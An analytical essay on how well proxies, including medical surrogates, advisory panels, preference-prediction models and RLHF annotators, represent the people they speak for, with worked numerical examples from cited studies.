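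Both sides lose from this. The developer's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no advice at all. It would be only 0.01 if the developer let the charity set the rule. The charity's average loss is about 0.041, and it too would fall to 0.01 if the charity could somehow bind itself to report *x* truthfully. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that with squared losses the adviser and the decision-maker always agree on which equilibrium is better, namely the more informative one. They may not reach it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the developer ignores the charity and the charity has no reason to say anything useful. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained an error, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

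The result depends on a single adviser, a single scale and no way to check the advice. Relaxing these assumptions can help. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an association that always wants higher fees might be believable about which of two uses its members mind more, as long as it would earn the same from both. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, since even a slight preference between the goods might determine what the seller says.

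### Who writes the options

A developer might avoid relying on a spokesperson by drafting two rules and letting the affected people vote, but it still matters where the drafts come from. In *Of the People*, Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017) study majority votes between two candidates, which may be people or ideas. They place voters and candidates in a space where distance represents disagreement, and each voter picks the nearer candidate.

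In the simplest example from Cheng and colleagues, just under half the voters are at −1 on a line, and just over half are slightly to the right of 0. The candidates are at −1 and 1. The voters near 0 slightly prefer the candidate at 1 because he is closer, so he wins. The average distance from the voters is about 1.5 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser. Cheng and colleagues call the ratio of the winner's average distance to the better candidate's the *distortion*. Here it is about 3, the upper limit for a majority vote between two candidates.

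No voter in that example is near 1, so the winner could not have come from the electorate. Some voters have to move to 1 before he can be a candidate, but he becomes a less bad choice as more of them move, and he will rarely stand if only a few do. The worst mixture has about 50% of voters at −1, 29% just right of centre and 21% at 1. Two candidates picked at random from these voters will be at −1 and 1 about 21% of the time, and the winner is then 1.83 times as far from the average voter as the loser. The better candidate wins every other contest, so the expected distortion is 1 + 0.207 × 0.83, or about 1.17.

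| Where both candidates come from | Worst expected distortion on a line | Worst expected distortion in any space |
|---|---|---|
| The voters themselves | 1.17 | Between 1.5 and 1.998 |
| Some other population | 2 | 2 |

The figure of 1.17 is an average over random pairs, so it is fairer to compare it with 2, the worst average when the candidates come from elsewhere. The abstract compares it with 3, which is the worst result of a single contest. When people's views lie on a line, the drop from 2 to 1.17 is still a big improvement. When people disagree in more complicated ways, Cheng and colleagues could prove only that the upper limit drops from 2 to 2 − 1/652. They conjecture that the true figure is 1.5.

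They also call the model "far too simplistic" to give reliable insights into choosing officials by lot. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) extends the analysis to many options and finds that the distortion stays very low when a randomly selected panel decides. For a developer, this means that a vote among users is a weaker safeguard if company staff wrote both drafts, even when the vote is fair.

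Proxies whom people choose can bring a result closer to what the whole group wants. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) observes that a small group of active voters often decides online polls. If absent voters can give their votes to someone else, people with central opinions should attract followers, and outliers should lose influence. A proxy may reduce the coverage error of a poll that only enthusiasts answer.

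### When to expect a large divergence

A proxy that gains from the outcome has a reason to recommend something other than what it believes people want. In the advice model, disclosing the gain only partly solves the problem, and a bias of a quarter of the scale is enough to make unverifiable advice useless, however expert the adviser.

A proxy who rarely hears from the people they represent depends on the few who do get in touch. *Constituency Representation in Congress* argues that legislators see only a few of the constituents affected by a given policy, mainly those who donate or contact the office. A member of a developer's advisory panel may hear even less from users, and so have to rely on colleagues' views or their own.

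A proxy's answer also depends on whether the people it represents can dismiss it. Ansolabehere and Jones report that members of Congress whose voting records conflict with their constituents' views are the most likely to lose office, which gives members a reason to limit the influence of their own interests. They don't seem to learn what voters want from this threat, because Broockman and Skovron found the same misperceptions among politicians in very competitive districts. A proxy that nobody can remove is therefore likely to differ from an elected one mainly in how far its answers depart from what it believes people want, and less in how accurate that belief is. Developers can estimate either difference only by asking the affected people the same questions.

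Finally, a divided group makes every other problem worse. Suppose half the group wants 20 and half wants 80, but three-quarters of the people a proxy hears from want 20. The proxy will hear an average of 35 when the true average is 50, an error of 15 points. If the two halves had wanted 45 and 55, the same imbalance would have produced an error of only 2.5 points.

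## How well do well-meaning proxies predict what a person wants?

Hospitals often ask a close relative to decide for a patient who can no longer speak. Doctors call these relatives *surrogates*. They usually mean well and have known the patient for years. They have less reason than a trade association to slant their advice, and because they speak for only one person, they can't mistake a vocal minority for a whole membership. Researchers can also check surrogates' predictions against the answers of people who can still speak for themselves. Surrogates therefore show how much error remains when a proxy is honestly trying to get the answer right.

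### Wrong about a third of the time

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with the same basic design. A person who can still make decisions reads about a medical crisis and says which treatments she would want. In one scenario, she is in a coma after a stroke, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Her surrogate reads the same scenario and predicts her answer, and the researchers count how often the predictions are correct.

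The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Spalding (2021) reviewed 25 studies in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* and also found poor agreement, but warned that the studies' methods were uneven and the results might not generalise.

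Most of the questions have two possible answers, so a coin toss would be right half the time. If a surrogate knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which equals 0.68 when *k* is 0.36. Under this assumption, surrogates know the answer in about a third of cases, whereas *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance.

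A coin flip is an easy standard for a proxy to beat. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who answered "no" for all of them would be right 75% of the time.

The three researchers turned this idea into a rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts a refusal. Where a scenario gave no odds, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios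 that could be compared were easier.)

Despite having known the patients for years, relatives predicted their wishes no better overall than a rule that used no information about the patient's character, beliefs or past. Relatives may still know things that the rule leaves out. They might recognise some patients with unusual wishes but lose that advantage by misreading others with ordinary ones.

### Choosing a different relative

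Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested whether some ways of choosing a surrogate work better than others. They recruited 253 people from 64 families in Switzerland and randomly picked one member of each family to play the patient. In a separate room, the patient imagined eight states of health, each with three life-threatening complications, and decided about treatment in each of the 24 cases. The relatives predicted these decisions alone and then together, with some families talking for an hour and a half.

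In another study, 618 people online and 50 recruited in retirement homes ranked ways of making such a decision, imagining themselves as either the patient or a relative.

| Who decides | Correct predictions | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A relative the patient chose | 68% | First |
| The family, after discussion | 71% | Second |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% | Third |
| The relative the law would assign | 70% | In the bottom three |
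| Any relative, picked at random | 67% | Not included |
| A physician | 65% in an earlier study | In the bottom three |
| A statistical rule | 75% and 79% in earlier studies | Last |

The earlier studies used other scenarios, so only the first five percentages are comparable, and those hardly differ. The type of scenario mattered much more. Relatives were right 85% of the time when over two-thirds of the "patients" wanted treatment, 70% when over two-thirds refused it, and 60% when opinion was divided. Where over two-thirds refused, always predicting refusal would have been right at least 66% of the time. Where opinion was divided, only families who discussed the question or voted were clearly better than chance at telling who wanted treatment.

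Relatives were worse at predicting refusals because, when in doubt, they tended to assume that the patient wanted treatment. The rule for tied votes therefore made more difference than the choice of relative. About 17% of the family votes were ties. If a tie counted as a refusal, families chose treatment 50% of the time, close to the patients' own 53%. If a tie counted as consent, they chose it 81% of the time, and accuracy dropped from 71% to 64%.

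### Projection

Relatives may project their own preferences onto the patient, much as Pereira's Swedish politicians did with voters. How accurate their predictions are then depends on how alike the two people are. Suppose 75% of a population would refuse a treatment. A proxy who always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time. One who projects onto a random stranger is right only when the two agree, which is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5% of the time. If couples tend to agree, a wife who projects onto her husband will do better than that, even if she knows nothing about his particular wishes. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, raise the possibility that correct predictions come from a shared background. They asked 90 pairs of relatives to rank 47 statements about the end of life, and found that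 surrogates were also poor at predicting the patient's broader outlook.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, compared what people choose for a partner with what they predict the partner would choose. Their 153 British participants, all in relationships, imagined a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that could either restore their health or leave them bedbound or unaware. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. They did this once for themselves, once on their partner's behalf, and once to predict their partner's own answers.

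Participants predicted the lowest chance of success at which their partner would accept treatment. On average, this was within two points of their own minimum, a difference small enough to be noise. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance almost five points below the minimum they predicted for the partner. Accurate beliefs would not have closed this second gap, which belongs to the interest term, because participants knowingly departed from their predictions. The experiment compared each participant's answers with one another and not with the partner's, so it can't show whether participants were mistaken in projecting their own preferences onto their partners.

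People who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt they knew were more confident in their decisions, but they were no more likely to decide as they thought the partner would. In interviews with older couples for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates said that a partner's wishes should govern the decision, but they could not entirely set aside their own. A proxy's confidence and good intentions are therefore weak evidence that the proxy's answer matches the patient's.

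### Who decides, and what is decided

Surrogates may not be at fault for some of the third of predictions they get wrong. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. If a woman would accept a ventilator on Monday but refuse it a month later, her son could predict wrongly on Monday even if he understands her well. However, changes of mind can't easily explain why surrogates' errors lean towards treatment. Patients in the Swiss families split almost evenly between accepting and refusing treatment, so random changes should have produced errors in both directions.

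A more radical reply is that accuracy is the wrong test because many people care more about who decides. Frey and colleagues quote earlier research reporting this about older patients, and their own participants ranked a relative of their choice first and the statistical rule last. Most patients want loved ones to decide for them, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, and this preference is especially strong in marginalised groups. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports a similar preference in over half its patients, and notes that most older Korean and Japanese adults would rather leave medical decisions to their families than make them alone.

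This is a good defence of a surrogate chosen by a patient who knew the surrogate might guess wrong. It is a weaker defence of a relative whom the law assigns, whom Frey's participants ranked near the bottom, and it gives almost no support to a proxy whom somebody else picked. For example, a teenager who did not choose the physician on a company's panel has no reason on these grounds to forgive the physician's errors.

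### Replacing the relative with a prediction

If a crude rule can predict patients' wishes as well as relatives do, a better rule might predict them more accurately. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a database of the treatment preferences of many kinds of people. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these details and learn what share of similar people would want antibiotics. The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed the idea as the *patient preference predictor*.

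*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal preferences. All three were better than participants' partners at predicting whether the participants would want resuscitation, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive that is depends on how evenly the answers were split. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, for example, a model that always predicted "yes" would be 65% accurate.

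Critics objected that decisions about a patient should not be based on statistics about similar people, because she may have had her own reasons for disagreeing with those people. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposed answer, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing, records or interviews. They had not finished testing a prototype by April 2026, but other researchers have tried simpler forms of personalisation.

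In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, train an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants entered their values and their tolerance for pain and cost, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. After each decision, they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and could correct the agent before the next scenario. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

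In nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the agent's reasons. The agent had therefore matched the original choice in only 56 of the 75 cases, or 75%. Always giving the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so personalisation added at most three matches, too few to distinguish from luck. A persuasive proxy can appear accurate if researchers measuring divergence ask the person only after the proxy has answered.

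Another test suggests that language models can fail to learn from examples of a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of individuals' moral judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. Giving language models twenty examples of a person's choices led to little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same twenty examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to pick a patient and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't extract it from the prompt. This study and the one in Singapore both used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

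*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma that even a better model would face. If a patient's emails discuss ventilators, her family could find and read them without a simulation of her. If the emails contain nothing relevant, text that resembles her writing is no guide to her medical choices. The dilemma is less convincing when the emails contain many faint clues, which together might reveal a preference that no relative would notice. Researchers could test this by hiding people's answers from the model and checking whether it predicts them more accurately than relatives do and more accurately than guessing the most common answer.

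Some critics would object even to an accurate proxy. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that respect for a patient's autonomy depends partly on how a decision is reached and by whom. Earp and colleagues point out that Starke and Jox later helped to build the Swiss predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* distinguishes a preference that a patient has considered and authorised from one that software has inferred. The model could narrow this gap by drafting an advance directive while the person can still correct it, a suggestion that Earp and colleagues welcome. She would then have approved the answer herself, although the nine conversions in Singapore suggest that the draft might also change her mind.

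### From one patient to millions of users

Nearly all this evidence comes from studies of hypothetical illnesses. Real surrogates decide under stress and grief, and Shalowitz and colleagues think they may do worse than the studies indicate. Nobody can check, because the patient can't confirm the surrogate's answer, and a patient who recovers may want something different by then. Proxies' judgments about chatbot rules are easier to check, because a researcher can ask a 15-year-old about a conversation she had last night.

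A surrogate also answers for one person, whereas an adviser on AI rules answers for a population, where errors about individuals may or may not cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 patients want a treatment, and relatives are right about what 68 of the 100 want. If the relatives misread 16 patients on each side, they will report that 50 want the treatment, which is right for the group. If they misread 7 who want it and 25 who don't, they will report that 68 want it, which is 18 too many, even though they are right about the same number of individuals.

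When a rule applies to everyone, the direction of a proxy's errors can therefore matter more than their number. An adviser who knows hundreds of teenagers might still recommend a stricter rule than most teenagers would want, if adults are as cautious on teenagers' behalf as Batteux's participants were on their partners'. By reading a good survey, even an adviser who has never met a teenager could describe teenagers' views correctly.

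## Do annotators' judgments stand for the public's?

Paid annotators could serve as something like survey respondents, because many people answer the same kinds of question and each can speak for themselves. But their answers describe the public's views only if the annotators resemble the public and say what they themselves think. Developers often have other aims when they recruit and instruct annotators.

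### Three jobs for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three things an annotator might be doing when she decides whether a chatbot's joke about a religion is harmful.

Under *extension*, an annotator says what the developer's staff would have said if they had had time to look. Staff can overrule her whenever they disagree, because the aim is to capture their view. Under *evidence*, she tells the developer something it doesn't already know, which may be a fact or a community's opinion of a type of joke. Under *authority*, her answer counts because she belongs to a representative group that is entitled to settle the matter even if the developer thinks the group is wrong. Coyne calls this group a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator has no such authority. The group has it because it is a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound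 by its decisions.

Each job calls for different working arrangements.

| Annotator's job | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to answer as the designers would | Which output fits company policy | Against the designers' own labels | One label per item; disagreement is error |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Whether the output is true, given what they know | By how far annotators agree | Usually one label per item |
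| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Whether most people would find it offensive | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce it | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Needs its own argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

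A developer cannot combine the first job with the last, a mixture that Coyne calls "flatly inconsistent". OpenAI openly chose the first for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening for agreement makes sense when hiring people to apply a rulebook, but not when trying to find out what the public thinks.

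Suppose that half of all applicants agree with the designers on 85% of test questions and the other half on 65%. A cut-off at 75% removes the second half. On a new question about whether to allow a joke, 80% of the first half would allow it, but only 20% of the second half would. The public is split 50–50, while the remaining annotators favour the joke by 80 to 20, so the cut-off has created a coverage error of 30 points. Two annotators picked at random now agree on this question 68% of the time instead of 50%, so a developer that watches only the agreement rate would conclude that its data had improved.

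In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne classes this as evidence. The annotators were still not a sample of the public, since most people would not pass a test of sophisticated conversation. The researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which let the researchers' own views influence the judgments. Coyne's examples of developers' own pipelines all date from 2022 or earlier, so they are a better guide to the ways developers can use annotators than to how they hire them now.

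Vague instructions also make it unclear whose values annotators' judgments reflect. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose idea of harm to use. One annotator may have applied company policy, another her own conscience and a third her guess about what other people think. A reward model trained on their answers would learn a mixture of the three.

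Coyne worries most about developers that describe the annotators' job one way in public and another way in practice. If a company screens annotators against its own labels and then says that the public judged an output acceptable, it seems to shift responsibility to people who had no real power to disagree. One might object that annotators can never hold authority over a developer that pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison holds only if the developer commits in advance not to replace or overrule annotators whose answers it dislikes.

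Most developers need different sources of judgment for different questions. Coyne would let a company apply its own taste to whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, ask knowledgeable people about medication doses, consult community standards on offensive words in songs, and let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much weight each set of answers should get when they conflict.

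The same distinctions apply when a language model does the rating. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a model ranks the outputs instead of a person. Coyne cites early research in which this did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In constitutional AI, the version that Anthropic's researchers proposed, the model applies written principles that the designers chose. The principles reflect the designers' judgment, but how the model interprets "harmful" depends on the text it learned from. If a representative outside group writes the principles, as in collective constitutional AI, the model extends that group's judgment instead. So when a model replaces annotators, the question of who decides becomes a question of who wrote the principles.

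### Insiders and outsiders

When annotators supply evidence about harm, it may matter whether the harm would fall on people like them. *Ingroup annotators* belong to the group that a text is about, and *outgroup annotators* do not. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared their judgments of posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women.

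The study used 2,520 short posts that a language model had written for an earlier dataset. GPT-4o wrote a hostile and a harmless Reddit-style conversation around each post. After the implausible conversations were discarded, 4,302 posts with a conversation remained, which brought the total to 6,822 with the original posts. In the United States, 828 annotators gave about 40,000 ratings. Three ingroup and three outgroup annotators rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

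The two sides gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues divide these cases into *missed harm*, which the ingroup saw and the outgroup did not, and *amplified harm*, which the outgroup saw and the ingroup did not. Amplified harm was more common overall, but the direction depended on the group:

- In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm.
- In posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where insiders did not.
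- In posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of error were closer to balanced.

A filter trained on ratings that miss harm leaves up posts that hurt people, while one trained on ratings that overstate it takes down posts that the group considers harmless, some of which its own members may have written. Outsiders did not reliably judge better when they could read the conversation around a post. This context reduced disagreement about Asian and Black people but increased it about the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

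Some of the 27.5% gap must be noise. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. With agreement that low, panels of three give unstable labels. Suppose 80% of insiders and 80% of outsiders would call a post toxic. A majority of three will call it toxic 89.6% of the time, so a panel from each group will give it different labels about 19% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. A second panel of insiders would show how much of the gap is this kind of noise.

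Noise is a weaker explanation for the direction of the errors. If both panels came from one population, missed and amplified harm would be equally common, apart from chance variation. The lopsided results for Asian people, women and several other groups are therefore better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% figure is. The balanced results for the remaining groups might be noise alone, or real differences that cancel out.

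The ingroup annotators were not representative of their groups either. Nine in ten of the Jewish annotators were men, and 93% of the ingroup annotators for posts about women were Christian. The posts were also synthetic, so the rate of disagreement on real posts could be higher or lower.

Suvarna and colleagues went on to train the same small language model on different sets of labels, and tested each version on 669 posts.

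| Labels used for training | Agreement with ingroup labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both sides | 74.9% |
| Ingroup only | 75.2% |

Training on ingroup labels beat training on pooled labels by 0.3 points, or about two posts out of 669. The comparison also favours ingroup training, because ingroup labels counted as the right answers. Training on outgroup labels alone did somewhat worse, but most of the improvement came from training on ratings from any group.

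Existing moderation tools did badly on the same test. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that reliance on outgroup ratings may be a cause, but their results fit poorly with that explanation. Tools such as OpenAI's moderation system and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, mainly erred by passing posts that the ingroup called toxic, while the outgroup annotators mainly erred by calling posts toxic that the ingroup did not.

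A correction that works for one kind of text may also fail for another. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people, matched to the American population by sex, age and race, rate 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness. People aged 60 to 64 rated the same comment about 0.3 points higher than the youngest group did, while men and women did not differ significantly. Black participants rated these ordinary comments about 0.3 points higher than White participants did, whereas the Black annotators in *ModelCitizens* were less inclined than outsiders to find harm in posts about Black people. A developer that adjusted for race by adding a fixed amount to every score would therefore improve one dataset and make the other worse.

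Pei and Jurgens also found that the comments' existing offensiveness scores correlated at 0.66 with White participants' ratings, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian participants. They infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. That may be right, but part of the gap comes from differences in how many ratings each group gave. Each comment had about nine ratings, most of them from White participants because the sample mirrors the country. An average of one or two ratings from Black or Asian participants is noisier than an average of several, which lowers its correlation with the existing scores.

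### Guessing what offends someone else

An outgroup annotator might represent another group better if the developer asked her to predict that group's reaction rather than give her own. Surrogates in hospitals face the same task. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested this with American political groups. Their annotators read 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos and said whether each comment offended them, and then whether it would offend people of the other political identities.

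Recruitment can produce a politically skewed pool of annotators. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, 66% of annotators were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. The researchers then set quotas so that at least six annotators from each group rated every comment.

The table compares each group's actual reactions to general political comments with two possible substitutes, the predictor's own reaction and the predictor's forecast. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

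| Whose reaction | Who predicts it | Agreement with predictor's own reaction | Agreement with predictor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Forecasts were barely better than reactions, averaging 0.39 in both columns. A developer trying to learn what offends Democrats would have learned about as much by asking Republicans what offended them as by asking Republicans to predict what offends Democrats. This could be because respondents projected their own reactions onto the other side, or because they tried to imagine the other side's reactions and were wrong as often as they were right.

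On the 600 comments that mentioned abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats (kappa = 0.57), but their forecasts matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A developer who checked these forecasts in the usual way, by measuring agreement between annotators, would have ranked them among the best data in the study. Proxies can agree because they share a stereotype, so high agreement doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

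The forecasts may have been wrong partly because the Democrats' own labels were unreliable. Each label came from only about six people, and if another six would have answered differently, nobody could have reliably predicted the result. To tell bad forecasting from unreliable labels, we would need to measure how much Democrats agreed with one another on these comments.

### Disagreement within a group

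Asking one member of the group is not enough, because members disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied *reclaimed slurs*, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. They collected 100 texts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at LGBTQ+ people and one at women. For each text, members of the group its slur targets said whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

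When annotators assumed that the author belonged to their own group, their agreement (alpha) was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. They agreed a little more about whether a text was derogatory, but alpha still never exceeded 0.33.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the slur against gay people because it seemed to belong to gay men. The study assigned the word to the whole LGBTQ+ community, but this interviewee felt like an outsider to it. The same interviewee wondered whether removing a post to protect one person was worth the harm to others who use the word. People also filled in missing context differently. One reader took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

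Only 21 people took part, recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and some spoke English as a second language. The exact levels of agreement are therefore weak evidence about these communities as a whole. But the annotators still disagreed, even though they were more alike in education and profession than members of these communities generally are.

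Some annotators may have misread the texts. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for signs of this in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The crowdworkers disagreed on almost half the posts. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

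HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they usually highlighted mostly the same words, and some pairs highlighted identical words. This suggests that they had noticed the same thing but drawn the line in different places, rather than read carelessly. With only three raters per post, though, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell a lasting difference in values from a passing whim.

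Using only the majority label removes this disagreement from the training data. A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones, and when it confused hate speech with offensiveness, its average confidence was still 71%. The 58% somewhat exaggerates its failure, because the "right" answer for a disputed post is often a 2–1 vote that three other people might have reversed. Two other training methods, which kept more information about which annotator gave which label, were no more accurate on disputed posts, but one made the model less confident in its errors.

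The number of people a developer asks matters as much as which group they belong to. Suppose 60% of a group wants a post removed. One randomly chosen member will give the minority's answer 40% of the time. A majority vote of three members will still do so about 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only about 2% of the time. Even then, the label "harmful" doesn't show that 40% disagree. Under Coyne's scheme, a developer collecting evidence about the community's views would record the 60% rather than the label.

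### Answers that change

Using annotators' judgments to stand for the public's assumes that annotators hold the views they report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. They draw on research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such *non-attitudes* from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

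In data that researchers use to study RLHF, annotators sometimes rate the same reply differently on different occasions, and these differences seem to reflect noise in some cases and competing values in others. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It's difficult to imagine what value judgment could lie behind any of those ratings. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both are reasonable things to care about.

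The wording of a request also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. In one extreme case, a person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across the pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

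Ghafouri and colleagues then found that dropping the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms would reverse the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, so the errors did not cancel out.

The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. In the simulated panels of five raters described in the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines the two, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of prompts. Panels of five would produce some flips even if the researchers had removed annotators at random.

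The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random prompts, rather than comparing the person's answers to the same question. For example, an annotator might rate a question about the history of gunpowder at 5 and a request for a bomb recipe at 95. If both prompts fall under "weapons", she will look inconsistent, although she has only paid attention to what each prompt asks. Another annotator who gives 90 to anything that mentions weapons will look reliable. Filtering by this measure could remove careful people and keep those who react to the topic, which might be why the remaining annotators were stricter.

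Whether a developer should drop inconsistent annotators depends on what the annotators are for. If they are checking facts, someone who calls the same dose safe on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday is a poor source. If they are supposed to represent the public, dropping them changes whose views are represented, and representatives are not usually removed for changing their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, politics and similar traits did little to predict inconsistency. Removing inconsistent annotators would therefore not exclude a recognisable group, but it would exclude the more permissive half of the opinions.

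Inconsistent answers can still contain information. If an annotator prefers one reply to another three times out of four, one could treat this as a weak preference and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences, but they object to treating all inconsistency this way, since some answers have no preference behind them and others depend only on wording. Consistent answers can also mislead. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass a consistency test while answering different questions.

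A proxy has no fixed answer to match when affected people change their minds, as patients sometimes do about treatment. OpenAI has surveyed the public about its rules, but asking people directly doesn't remove this problem, because respondents can also lack an opinion or be swayed by the wording.

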